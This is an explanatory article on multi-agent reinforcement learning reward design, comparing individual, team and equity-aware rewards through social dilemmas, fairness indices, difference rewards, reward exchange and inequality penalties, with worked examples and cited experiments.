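# Equity-aware rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: a shared objective against individual self-interest

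## What is the conflict between a shared goal, self-interest and equity?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include warehouse robots that divide up work and self-driving cars that share a road. Each program learns from a numerical reward, which the designer can base on the program's own gain, the whole group's gain, how evenly the gains are distributed, or a mixture of these. These aims often conflict.

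### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent is a learner that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a reward, and it learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one run of the task. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

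The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and one reward function per agent. At every step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and joint action, earlier history does not affect those probabilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this model differs little from the one for a single learner, with a tuple of actions replacing the single action and a list of rewards replacing the single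 reward.

The definition does not specify how the agents' rewards relate to one another. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the choice with a foraging task in which agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which require several agents working together. In one version, every agent receives +1 whenever any agent collects an item, so an idle agent earns as much as the ones that forage. In another, only the agents that took part in the collection receive +1, and the rest receive 0.

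A team reward gives every agent the same number, usually the sum or mean of all agents' gains. An individual reward depends only on what the agent itself gains. Some designs fall between the two. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), each of n agents keeps a fixed share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. When that share is 1/n, every agent receives the group's mean, which is a team reward.

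A team reward is suitable when the global objective, the quantity the whole group should maximise, is total output. A designer who also cares who gets the output can add an equity term, a part of the reward that depends on how gains are spread. This term can be an inequality penalty, which subtracts a measure of spread, or come from a welfare function, which combines all the agents' returns into one score. Equity can also be handled outside the reward. In *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), the agents share a single team reward, and a separate fairness constraint limits what they learn.

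### Self-interest against the group

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual simple example of the conflict between an agent and its group. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3, and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4, called the temptation, and the exploited cooperator gets 1. These numbers only rank the four outcomes for each agent from worst to best. Albrecht and colleagues list the game in this form among the 78 structurally distinct games for two agents with two actions each.

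| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each agent has an individual reward. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Agent 1 therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

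Each defection raises the defector's reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, so the total is 6 with no defectors, 5 with one and 4 with two. If each agent instead receives the total as its reward, cooperating gives it 6 rather than 5 when the other agent cooperates, and 5 rather than 4 when the other agent defects. The best action therefore changes from defecting to cooperating, although the environment is the same.

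Games in which self-interest conflicts with a shared goal are called social dilemmas. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines them by three conditions. An agent that cooperates raises the group's welfare, whatever the others do; an agent that defects does better for itself; and every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In the strict form, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever the others choose, and the resulting equilibrium has the lowest group welfare of any outcome. In a partial dilemma, an agent does better by defecting only against some of the others' choices.

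When villagers have free access to a forest, each gains from every extra tree he fells, while the damage from overcutting falls on all of them. This is a commons dilemma, in which agents deplete a resource they share. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes it from a public goods dilemma, in which somebody must make a personal sacrifice to provide what everyone enjoys, and each agent would rather leave that to the others. File-sharing networks have this problem with users who download and never upload. In such settings, "cooperate" and "defect" are whole policies, such as felling trees at a sustainable rate over many seasons, rather than single moves. The benefit of defecting comes at once, while the harm builds up slowly.

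Repetition can also give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. If the two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to defect forever after the first betrayal, a betrayal earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while continued cooperation earns 3 per round. For these payoffs, Garrido-Merchán's formula gives a break-even discount factor of (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, so agents with a discount factor above 1/2 do better by continuing to cooperate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation.

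Equity matters less here than one might expect. Mutual cooperation gives (3, 3) and mutual defection gives (2, 2). Both are perfectly equal, so a measure of spread distinguishes them from the lopsided outcome (4, 1) but not from each other. Concern for the worst-off agent does not always favour cooperation either, because an agent that starts cooperating while the other still defects lowers the smaller payoff from 2 to 1. For this reason, under the definition that Willis and colleagues use, the prisoner's dilemma is no longer a social dilemma when group welfare is measured by the minimum payoff instead of the total.

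### The total against the spread

Suppose three agents have three possible outcomes, written as lists of returns: A = (9, 2, 1), B = (4, 3, 3) and C = (2, 2, 2). Outcome A has the largest total but gives three quarters of it to one agent. Outcome B has a slightly smaller total and divides it almost evenly. Outcome C gives every agent the same low return.

| Measure | A = (9, 2, 1) | B = (4, 3, 3) | C = (2, 2, 2) |
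|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.56 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Min-max ratio | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Jain index | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1 |

The sum measures efficiency, which is the group's total return regardless of who receives it. The minimum is the return of the worst-off agent. The other five rows measure the spread of returns across agents.

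The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In A, the mean is 4 and the distances are 5, −2 and −3. Their squares average 12.67, so the standard deviation is 3.56. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The min-max ratio is the smallest return divided by the largest.

The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, compares every agent with every other:

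G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i, n is the number of agents, and G = 0 means perfect equality. The gaps between returns in A are 7, 8 and 1. The double sum counts each gap twice, which makes 32, and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 12 = 72, so G = 32/72 ≈ 0.44.

The Jain index runs the other way, with 1 for perfect equality:

J = (Σᵢ Rᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ Rᵢ²)

For A this is 144 / (3 × 86) = 0.56. The index comes from computer networking, where Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, wanted a number that did not depend on the unit of measurement. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, does depend on it. By their calculation, payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4, and the same payments in cents have a variance of 40,000. The min-max ratio is the same in any unit, but it depends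 only on the smallest and largest payments, so it is equal for 1, 3, 5 and 1, 4, 5. Their own index is easy to interpret. If 10 people out of 100 share a sum equally and the other 90 get nothing, the index is 0.10. It is also a function of the coefficient of variation, J = 1/(1 + CV²), so the two always rank outcomes from most to least equal in the same order.

Although these indices do not depend on the unit, they still depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to every return in A lowers the Gini index from 0.44 to 0.13, while the standard deviation stays at 3.56. This matters in reinforcement learning because the zero of a reward scale is often arbitrary. Adding a constant to every payoff of the prisoner's dilemma does not change the agents' incentives, but it changes how unequal the outcome (4, 1) looks. The Jain index also requires non-negative returns, but many tasks include penalties.

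A has the highest sum, and B has the highest minimum. C ranks first on all five measures of spread, although every agent is better off in B, with 4, 3 and 3 against 2, 2 and 2. In economic terms, B Pareto-dominates C, because moving from C to B makes some agents better off and none worse off. Moving from B to C is levelling down, which reduces inequality by making some agents worse off and none better off.

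The choice between A and B is different because someone loses either way. Moving from A to B, the first agent loses 5, the other two gain 1 and 2, and the total falls by 2. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good exchange. Self-interest does not settle it, since the first agent wants A and the others want B. If the agents were greedy voters, each backing the option it values most, B would win by two votes to one. C would get no votes, but a designer who only minimised spread would choose it.

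### Equal shares and equitable shares

All the measures in the table treat equal returns as the ideal, but equality of outcomes is not always what people mean by fairness. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe work on distributing vaccines, where a uniform allocation may be unfair because some people are at greater risk due to their age or position in the network of contacts. Agents can also differ in ability. In the benchmark version of the foraging task, agents who collect an item together divide the reward in proportion to their skill levels, so a level 2 agent gets twice as much as a level 1 partner. A formula for spread cannot determine whether this is unequal treatment or a fair return on ability.

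Jain and colleagues account for unequal entitlements without changing the formula for their index. They divide each allocation by what the recipient is entitled to and apply the index to the results. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, the index reaches 1 when that customer receives two thirds of the resource. When users ask for different amounts, the input can instead be the fraction of its demand that each user receives.

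Adjusting for capacity can change which outcome ranks as most equitable. If the first of the three agents can achieve three times as much as either of the others, its return is divided by three. Outcome A becomes (3, 2, 1), and its Jain index rises from 0.56 to 0.86. Outcome C becomes (0.67, 2, 2), and its index falls from 1 to 0.86. A and C now tie, and B ranks first at 0.91. The adjusted measure is often closer to what a designer wants, but it requires a defensible estimate of each agent's capacity, and the ranking is only as reliable as those estimates.

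### The reward in training and the measure in evaluation

Researchers may train agents to maximise one quantity and then judge them by another. Albrecht and colleagues note, for example, that researchers often train agents on discounted returns but report undiscounted ones, which are easier to read. The policy therefore never learned to maximise the reported number. The choice of discount factor can change which policy is optimal. In their small Mars rover example, one route is optimal with a discount factor of 0.95 and another with a factor of 0.5.

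When all agents share one reward, the natural measure of success is that reward or the win rate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found that all the team-game methods it covered used one of these. When agents' interests diverge, no single measure is enough. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) therefore introduced four measures: efficiency, equality (1 minus the Gini index), sustainability (how late in the episode rewards arrive, on average) and peace (how rarely agents put one another out of action). *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) still reports both average resources and the Gini index.

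An agent can score well on equality without any equity term. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) tested a learned agent that decided how much of a common pool to offer each human player. In the first experiment, the agent produced about 150 per cent more surplus than the best of the simpler allocation rules, with a much lower Gini index of just over 0.2, although it was not trained to promote equality. It offered little when the pool was low and gave more, and more evenly, as the pool grew.

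Efficiency and equality happened to coincide there, but an equality score alone could not have shown this, because two agents that learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma also end with equal payoffs of (2, 2), a Gini index of 0 and a Jain index of 1.

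## What do pure self-interest and a pure team reward each produce?

The two simplest designs, an individual reward and a team reward, have no equity term. Enough self-interested learners can ruin a shared resource. A team reward encourages agents to coordinate, but they often do so by having some do the work while others collect the gains. Designers can also mix the two rewards.

### Self-interested learners

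Commons Harvest is a simulated orchard in which agents pick apples from six patches. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Willis and colleagues trained self-interested learners in this orchard, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. They repeated this five times from different random starting points. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five runs. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly stripped the patches and nothing grew back.

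The reason, as in the villagers' forest, is that the picker gets the whole value of an apple but bears only part of the damage. Suppose that taking one extra apple reduces the group's later harvest by 4.5 apples, and that this loss falls equally on everyone. In a group of four, the picker loses 4.5/4 ≈ 1.13 apples, which is more than it gained. In a group of five, it loses 0.9, so it gains 0.1 apples overall. The picker's share of the same loss shrinks as the group grows. Overpicking raises an agent's reward at first, but once all the agents do it, each ends up with less than if they had all shown restraint.

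Farmers who sell in the same market face a similar problem, because the price of a crop falls when many of them harvest it at once. *Comparative Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Crop Planning Decision Support* (Mahajan, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) compared three planning methods on simulated greenhouses in Telangana, India. In independent Q-learning, each simulated farmer learned from its own income and treated the others as part of the environment. An agent-by-agent method improved one farmer's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. The third method, rollout, planned the farmers' actions jointly.

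The two coordinated methods each earned about 500,000 rupees in total, much more than the independent learners. Under rollout, each farmer made around 100,000 rupees, but the agent-by-agent method left one farmer with nothing. Some of the independent learners lost money.

This is only weak evidence about self-interest, because the methods differ in more than the reward. The agent-by-agent method worked backwards from the end of the year using a model of the crops, while the independent learners learned by trial and error as the others kept changing their behaviour. The agent-by-agent method also maximised the product of the farmers' returns instead of the sum, and a product already favours an even spread. Rollout mostly gave the farmers similar actions, which may explain their similar incomes. Mahajan and colleagues warn that such similar actions could flood a real market. Rollout was also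 slow, taking over 3,500 seconds for 20 agents.

### One reward for the whole team

Under a team reward, the full loss of 4.5 apples counts in every agent's reward, so the extra apple is no longer worth taking. But a team reward is harder to learn from. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, notes that an agent gets the same reward whether its action helped, duplicated a teammate's or did nothing. Working out each agent's contribution from the group's result is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the group grows because less of the reward depends on any one agent.

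A pure team reward can produce a "lazy agent", a term from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One becomes the better scorer. The team then scores fewer goals on average when the weaker player shoots than when the better one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

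Their remedy, value decomposition, learns an estimate of the team's future reward that is a sum of separate terms, one per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training compares only the sum of the agents' terms with the team reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own term. In tests on two-player tasks, the method worked much better than a single central learner or independent learners on a team reward. It improves learning, but the agents still maximise the team's total regardless of who receives it.

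Coordination can remain poor even when every agent has the right incentive. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a team reward picked fewer apples in total than one agent alone. All seven would have received a higher reward if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples.

That hypothetical solution also shows how optimizing a team reward can sacrifice individuals. Every agent receives the same training reward, so measuring the spread of that reward would always show perfect equality. Equity depends on what each agent itself gains from the task, such as the apples it picks, and a team reward does not limit how uneven those gains can be.

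Clean Up, another environment that Willis and colleagues used, shows the sacrifice clearly. Seven agents pick apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing directly. In one recorded run, three self-interested agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the growth. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

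In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) saw the same division of labour in a four-agent version. When they trained agents on the collective return, one agent monopolised the apples and another mostly cleaned. The Gini index of the agents' own returns was 0.558. Agents trained on individual rewards had a similar index, 0.522, but they had failed to learn the task and so earned little.

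### Coordination and unequal roles in a pursuit game

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, compared individual and team rewards in a game where three pursuers chase one evader. The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. The evader always moves at speed 1.0. Over 125,000 training episodes, the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4. Speed serves as a measure of skill because a pursuer faster than the evader can catch it by running straight at it, while slower pursuers have to work together.

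With individual rewards, a pursuer earned the capture reward of 50 only for its own captures, and the success rate dropped quickly once the pursuers' speed was 1.0 or lower, which is no faster than the evader. These pursuers did no better than a simple rule of heading straight for the evader. Pursuers with a team reward kept up their success rate down to a speed of 0.5, half that of the evader.

The team achieved this by dividing into roles, with two pursuers herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The third pursuer's role emerged during training and was not set by the rules. Individual rewards also spread captures unevenly. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, one pursuer made most of the captures, while the others never received a positive reward and gradually lost the ability to chase. In that range, self-interest was less efficient than the team reward and not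 reliably fair.

Grupen and colleagues measured fairness by how well an agent's identity predicts whether it will make the capture. The score is the entropy, or unpredictability, of an even distribution of captures minus the entropy of the actual distribution. For three pursuers, it is 0 when each is equally likely to make the capture and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when the same one always does. A low score does not imply success, because the score also falls when the pursuers are so slow that they all fail.

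Their first remedy, Fair-E, makes the agents' joint policy equivariant, so if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. Giving all the agents identical network parameters is enough to ensure this. If the agents also have equal abilities and their starting positions favour nobody, each has the same chance of receiving any given reward. One pursuer may still collect everything in a single episode, but it will not be the same one every time. The restriction also prevents permanent roles, since agents with identical policies cannot specialise as herders or capturers. Below a speed of 0.9, Fair-E's success rate fell much faster than that of the unrestricted team.

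The softer version, Fair-ER, lets each agent have its own parameters but penalises it for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. For each pair of agents, the penalty is 1 − cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), multiplied by a weight λ, where θᵢ and θⱼ are the headings they would choose. Before weighting, it is 0 for identical headings and 2 for opposite ones. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team lost a little fairness and maintained its success rate until speed fell to 0.7. With λ = 1, it did worse than under Fair-E.

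The effect of fairness on success therefore depended on skill. At speeds of about 0.8 or higher, a fairer policy reduced success little or not at all. At lower speeds, success dropped quickly as λ rose, because fixed roles had become the only effective way to catch the evader. This evidence comes from one game with three identical pursuers, and the proof behind Fair-E does not cover teams whose members differ in ability.

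### Paying each agent for what it adds

Difference rewards are a direct reply to the credit assignment problem. Each agent receives the team reward minus the team reward that would have resulted if it had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here, s is the state, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward R by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the reward that comes from teammates.

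Because the formula requires an outcome that never happened, computing it takes either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state, according to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020). The paper adds that the choice of default action can also cause problems. A well-known alternative, COMA, trains a network called a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. It credits the agent with the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction over all its actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one.

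Moghaddasi tested exact difference rewards and a learned critic on a simulated wildfire with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The simulator could replay any step without one agent's firefighting while keeping the random spread of the fire the same. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 20.9% with exact difference rewards and 26.6% with a team reward. Difference rewards did better than the team reward in all eight pairs of runs, and better in all eight comparisons with a local reward given to each agent for treating cells on or next to the fire. The learned critic did no better than the team reward. It predicted the team's return well, but the credit it gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

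*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained several agents to examine regions of a scan and another to combine their findings into a report, and found that a shared reward was sufficient. The difference reward required removing one regional agent's findings, which put the combining agent in an unfamiliar situation, so the reward partly measured how well the combining agent handled the missing findings. For language-model teams, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also removes one agent at a time, which takes less computation than testing every possible subgroup.

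Better credit assignment does not make outcomes more equal. Suppose one agent cleans a river while another picks 10 apples, and there would be no apples if either were absent. Each agent has a difference reward of 10 − 0 = 10, but the cleaner gets no apples and the picker gets all 10. If they took turns, lost some time changing places and picked 4.5 apples each, the total would fall to 9, and so would each difference reward if both agents were still essential. Difference rewards would then favour keeping one agent as the permanent cleaner, as the team reward does, and would make that role easier to learn.

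### Keeping a share of one's own reward

The simplest mixture of the two designs is the sharing rule described earlier, known as reward exchange. If each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward, agent i ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, where s = 1 is pure self-interest and s = 1/n is a team reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation is still their best choice. A high s* means that a little sharing is enough to make cooperation the best choice.

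Suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives weight s to its own payoff and 1 − s to the other agent's. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting gives 4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s and defecting gives 2. In both cases, cooperating is better when s is below 2/3, and the agent is indifferent at exactly 2/3.

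Suppose there are two agents, and defecting raises an agent's own reward by g and lowers the other's by h, whatever the other does. An agent then does better by cooperating when sg < (1 − s)h, so the threshold is s* = h/(g + h). Here g = 1 and h = 2, so s* = 2/3. In their earlier paper on one-shot games, Willis and colleagues use g = 1 and h = 3, which gives s* = 3/4.

Larger groups need more sharing if the benefit of cooperating is spread among more agents. Suppose defecting still gains 1, and cooperating gives the others 3 in total. An agent now receives only (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other agent's reward, so the limit on s becomes 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/3 for seven. If the agents instead stand in a circle and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each needs a stake only in that neighbour's reward. When each agent shares only with the one that helps it, the limit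 rises to 3/4, however many agents there are.

In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use as an example, n players have $1 each and can put any part of it into a fund. The fund multiplies the part of each contribution up to a threshold by k₁ and the rest by a smaller number k₂, then divides the total equally among all the players. Both multipliers are greater than 1 and less than n. A contributed dollar therefore returns only k₁/n or k₂/n to the contributor, which is less than a dollar, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Under reward exchange, a player who keeps a dollar gets only s of it. The return from the fund is unchanged, because everyone receives the same amount and the transfers cancel. With n = 4, k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2, players contribute up to the threshold when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and contribute everything when s is below 1/2.

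Exchange also changes how evenly the rewards are spread. Subtracting one agent's formula from another's gives

Rᵢ′ − Rⱼ′ = [s − (1 − s)/(n − 1)] (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Every gap between the agents' payoffs shrinks by the same factor, and the total payoff stays the same. With two agents and s = 2/3, the factor is 1/3, so payoffs of (4, 1) become (3, 2).

This improves equity only if the agents really receive the transfers. Suppose seven agents in Clean Up each keep a quarter of their reward and split the rest equally among the other six. One agent cleans full time, and the others pick equal numbers of apples. After the exchange, the cleaner has 12.5% of the total reward and each picker has 14.6%. If the apples are income and the transfers are payments, the result is close to equal. If the exchange is only a calculation inside the training program, the cleaner still has no apples. For this reason, Kim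 and Sycara use a stricter standard and judge fairness by each agent's own task reward, excluding gifts.

### How much self-interest can learning agents keep?

In an environment like Commons Harvest, s* can't be calculated from a payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by experiment. They started with the self-interested agents described above, which had already learned to overpick, and lowered s in steps of 9,000 episodes each until the agents had a team reward. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, so if they still move to cooperation, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable at that value of s. The estimate is the largest s whose total reward, across five runs, was not statistically worse than the best. The table gives the average total reward near the thresholds.

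| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated self-interest level, s, is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. With seven agents, a team reward corresponds to s = 1/7 ≈ 0.14, so agents can keep about twice that share. An agent values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's at s = 0.29, and twice as much at s = 0.25.

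The Commons Harvest threshold is clear, since the total almost doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Clean Up threshold is less certain. Willis and colleagues ruled out 0.29 there because its p-value, 0.06, was below their cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33.

They then trained new groups from agents that had only ever played alone. Fully selfish groups again failed to cooperate. Groups at the estimated self-interest level cooperated and did slightly better than groups with a team reward, perhaps because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn what its actions achieve. Groups just above that level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimated level is therefore safe for escaping established selfish behaviour, though cooperation can sometimes emerge with less sharing.

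A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because green mushrooms were a better choice than red ones even for a selfish agent. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, green ones, worth 2 divided among everyone, or blue ones, which give 3 to the other agents and nothing to the eater. A green mushroom brings its eater only 0.4, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each agent also gains 0.4 whenever another eats a green one. If all five eat green at the same rate, each gets 2 per round, compared with 1 from eating red.

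Reward exchange did not help in this environment, and total reward was highest when one agent defected, so the environment does not meet the definition of a social dilemma. Agents that trained together from the start ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, because the benefit of green ones came too late for them to connect it with their own actions. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups found the better strategy. Poor results from self-interested learners can therefore reflect a failure to learn what is in their own interest.

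### Adjusting the learning step instead of the reward

Reward exchange uses one fixed mixture throughout training, whereas Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, changes the balance as the agents learn. Each agent has its own expected return and the group's average as separate objectives. For each objective, FCGrad computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that objective fastest. When the two gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted average of them. When they conflict (their inner product is negative), it follows the gradient of the objective with the lower current value, after removing the part that would harm the other objective.

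For example, let the individual gradient be (1, 0) and the collective gradient (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. If the agent's return is below the average, FCGrad changes its individual gradient to (0.5, 0.5). This still raises the agent's own return and, for a small step, leaves the average unchanged. If the agent's return is above the average, it follows (0, 1), which raises the average and leaves its own return unchanged.

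Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step by an agent lowers neither its own return nor the average return. They also prove that the gap between the two shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring and the step sizes meet certain conditions, though they acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice. If the gap closes for every agent, all their returns become equal. However, one agent's step can still lower another agent's return, so an agent can lose when all of them update at once.

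The FCGrad experiments used Clean Up, Harvest and a coin game, with some agents in better positions than others. In the coin game, every coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's return by 2. On average, 15 of every 16 coins are green. The total return is highest when each agent takes only its own colour, which gives the green agent 15 and the red agent 1. To make the returns equal, the red agent would have to take 3.5 of the green coins, which would give each agent 4.5 and cut the total from 16 to 9. The table shows the Gini index of the agents' own returns, averaged over four runs.

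| Training method | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Weighted average of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad produced the most equal returns of these four methods in every game, and in Clean Up its average return was about as high as that of agents trained on the collective return. In the coin game and Clean Up, a plain weighted average of the two objectives' gradients removed most of the inequality, and the special treatment of conflicts made a smaller difference. The weight on the collective objective also needed tuning, from 0.5 in the coin game to 0.8 in Harvest.

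### When altruism makes outcomes worse

More concern for the group does not always improve the result. In a strict social dilemma, cooperation raises the total reward whatever the others do, so enough reward sharing always makes cooperation the best choice. In other games, a change helps only if several agents make it together, and an altruistic agent may not make it first because moving alone would hurt the others.

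*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies players who minimise (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost. When the total is the sum of the players' costs, this gives the same incentives as reward exchange with s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)α). With two players, α = 1/2 corresponds to s = 2/3.

One of their examples shows how altruism can keep a group in a worse outcome. Two players choose between a facility that costs 1 and another that costs 4, and players who use the same facility split its cost. If both use the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch and pay 1. With α = 1/2, a player weighs its own cost and the total equally, so staying counts as ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. Switching alone lowers the player's own cost to 1 but raises the total to 5, because the other player now pays the full 4. That counts as ½ × 1 + ½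 × 5 = 3, so the player gains nothing by switching. Both can remain at the expensive facility, for a total of 4 instead of 1. With a pure team objective, they could be stuck at a facility of any price, because the first to leave always adds 1 to the total.

The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss by dividing the total cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games, players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. When delays grow linearly with the number of users, the worst-case ratio is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), a bound that Chen and colleagues credit to Caragiannis and colleagues. The ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1).

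By contrast, the bound on the best equilibrium improves with altruism. For the same games, Chen and colleagues show that the best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism, α, rises from 0 to 1. Altruism makes both good and bad arrangements stable, so the result depends on which one the agents reach. The worst case also improves in some simpler games. When all players choose a single resource from the same set, the worst-case ratio for equilibria without randomisation is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1.

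Mixing altruistic and selfish agents can also cause problems. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers roads shared by altruistic self-driving cars and selfish human commuters. On a broad class of networks, adding altruistic cars can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish, and the potential harm is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) examines the conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to reduce total congestion. A designer who controls only some of the cars would need to check those conditions before rewarding them based on everyone's travel time.

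## What happens when a penalty for inequality is added to the reward?

The most common way to add equity to a team reward is to subtract a penalty when the agents' returns are uneven. Every agent then receives

R = Σᵢ Rᵢ − w × S

where S is a measure of spread and w is a weight that the designer chooses. A moderate weight can stop one agent from taking most of the gains. A heavier one can make the agents give up gains that would have harmed nobody.

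### How the weight changes the best outcome

The three outcomes used earlier, A = (9, 2, 1), B = (4, 3, 3) and C = (2, 2, 2), show both effects. Their scores, using the standard deviation to measure spread, are as follows.

| Weight w | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 10.00 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 10.22 | 9.76 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 8.44 | 9.53 | 6 | B |
| 5 | −5.80 | 7.64 | 6 | B |
| 10 | −23.59 | 5.29 | 6 | C |

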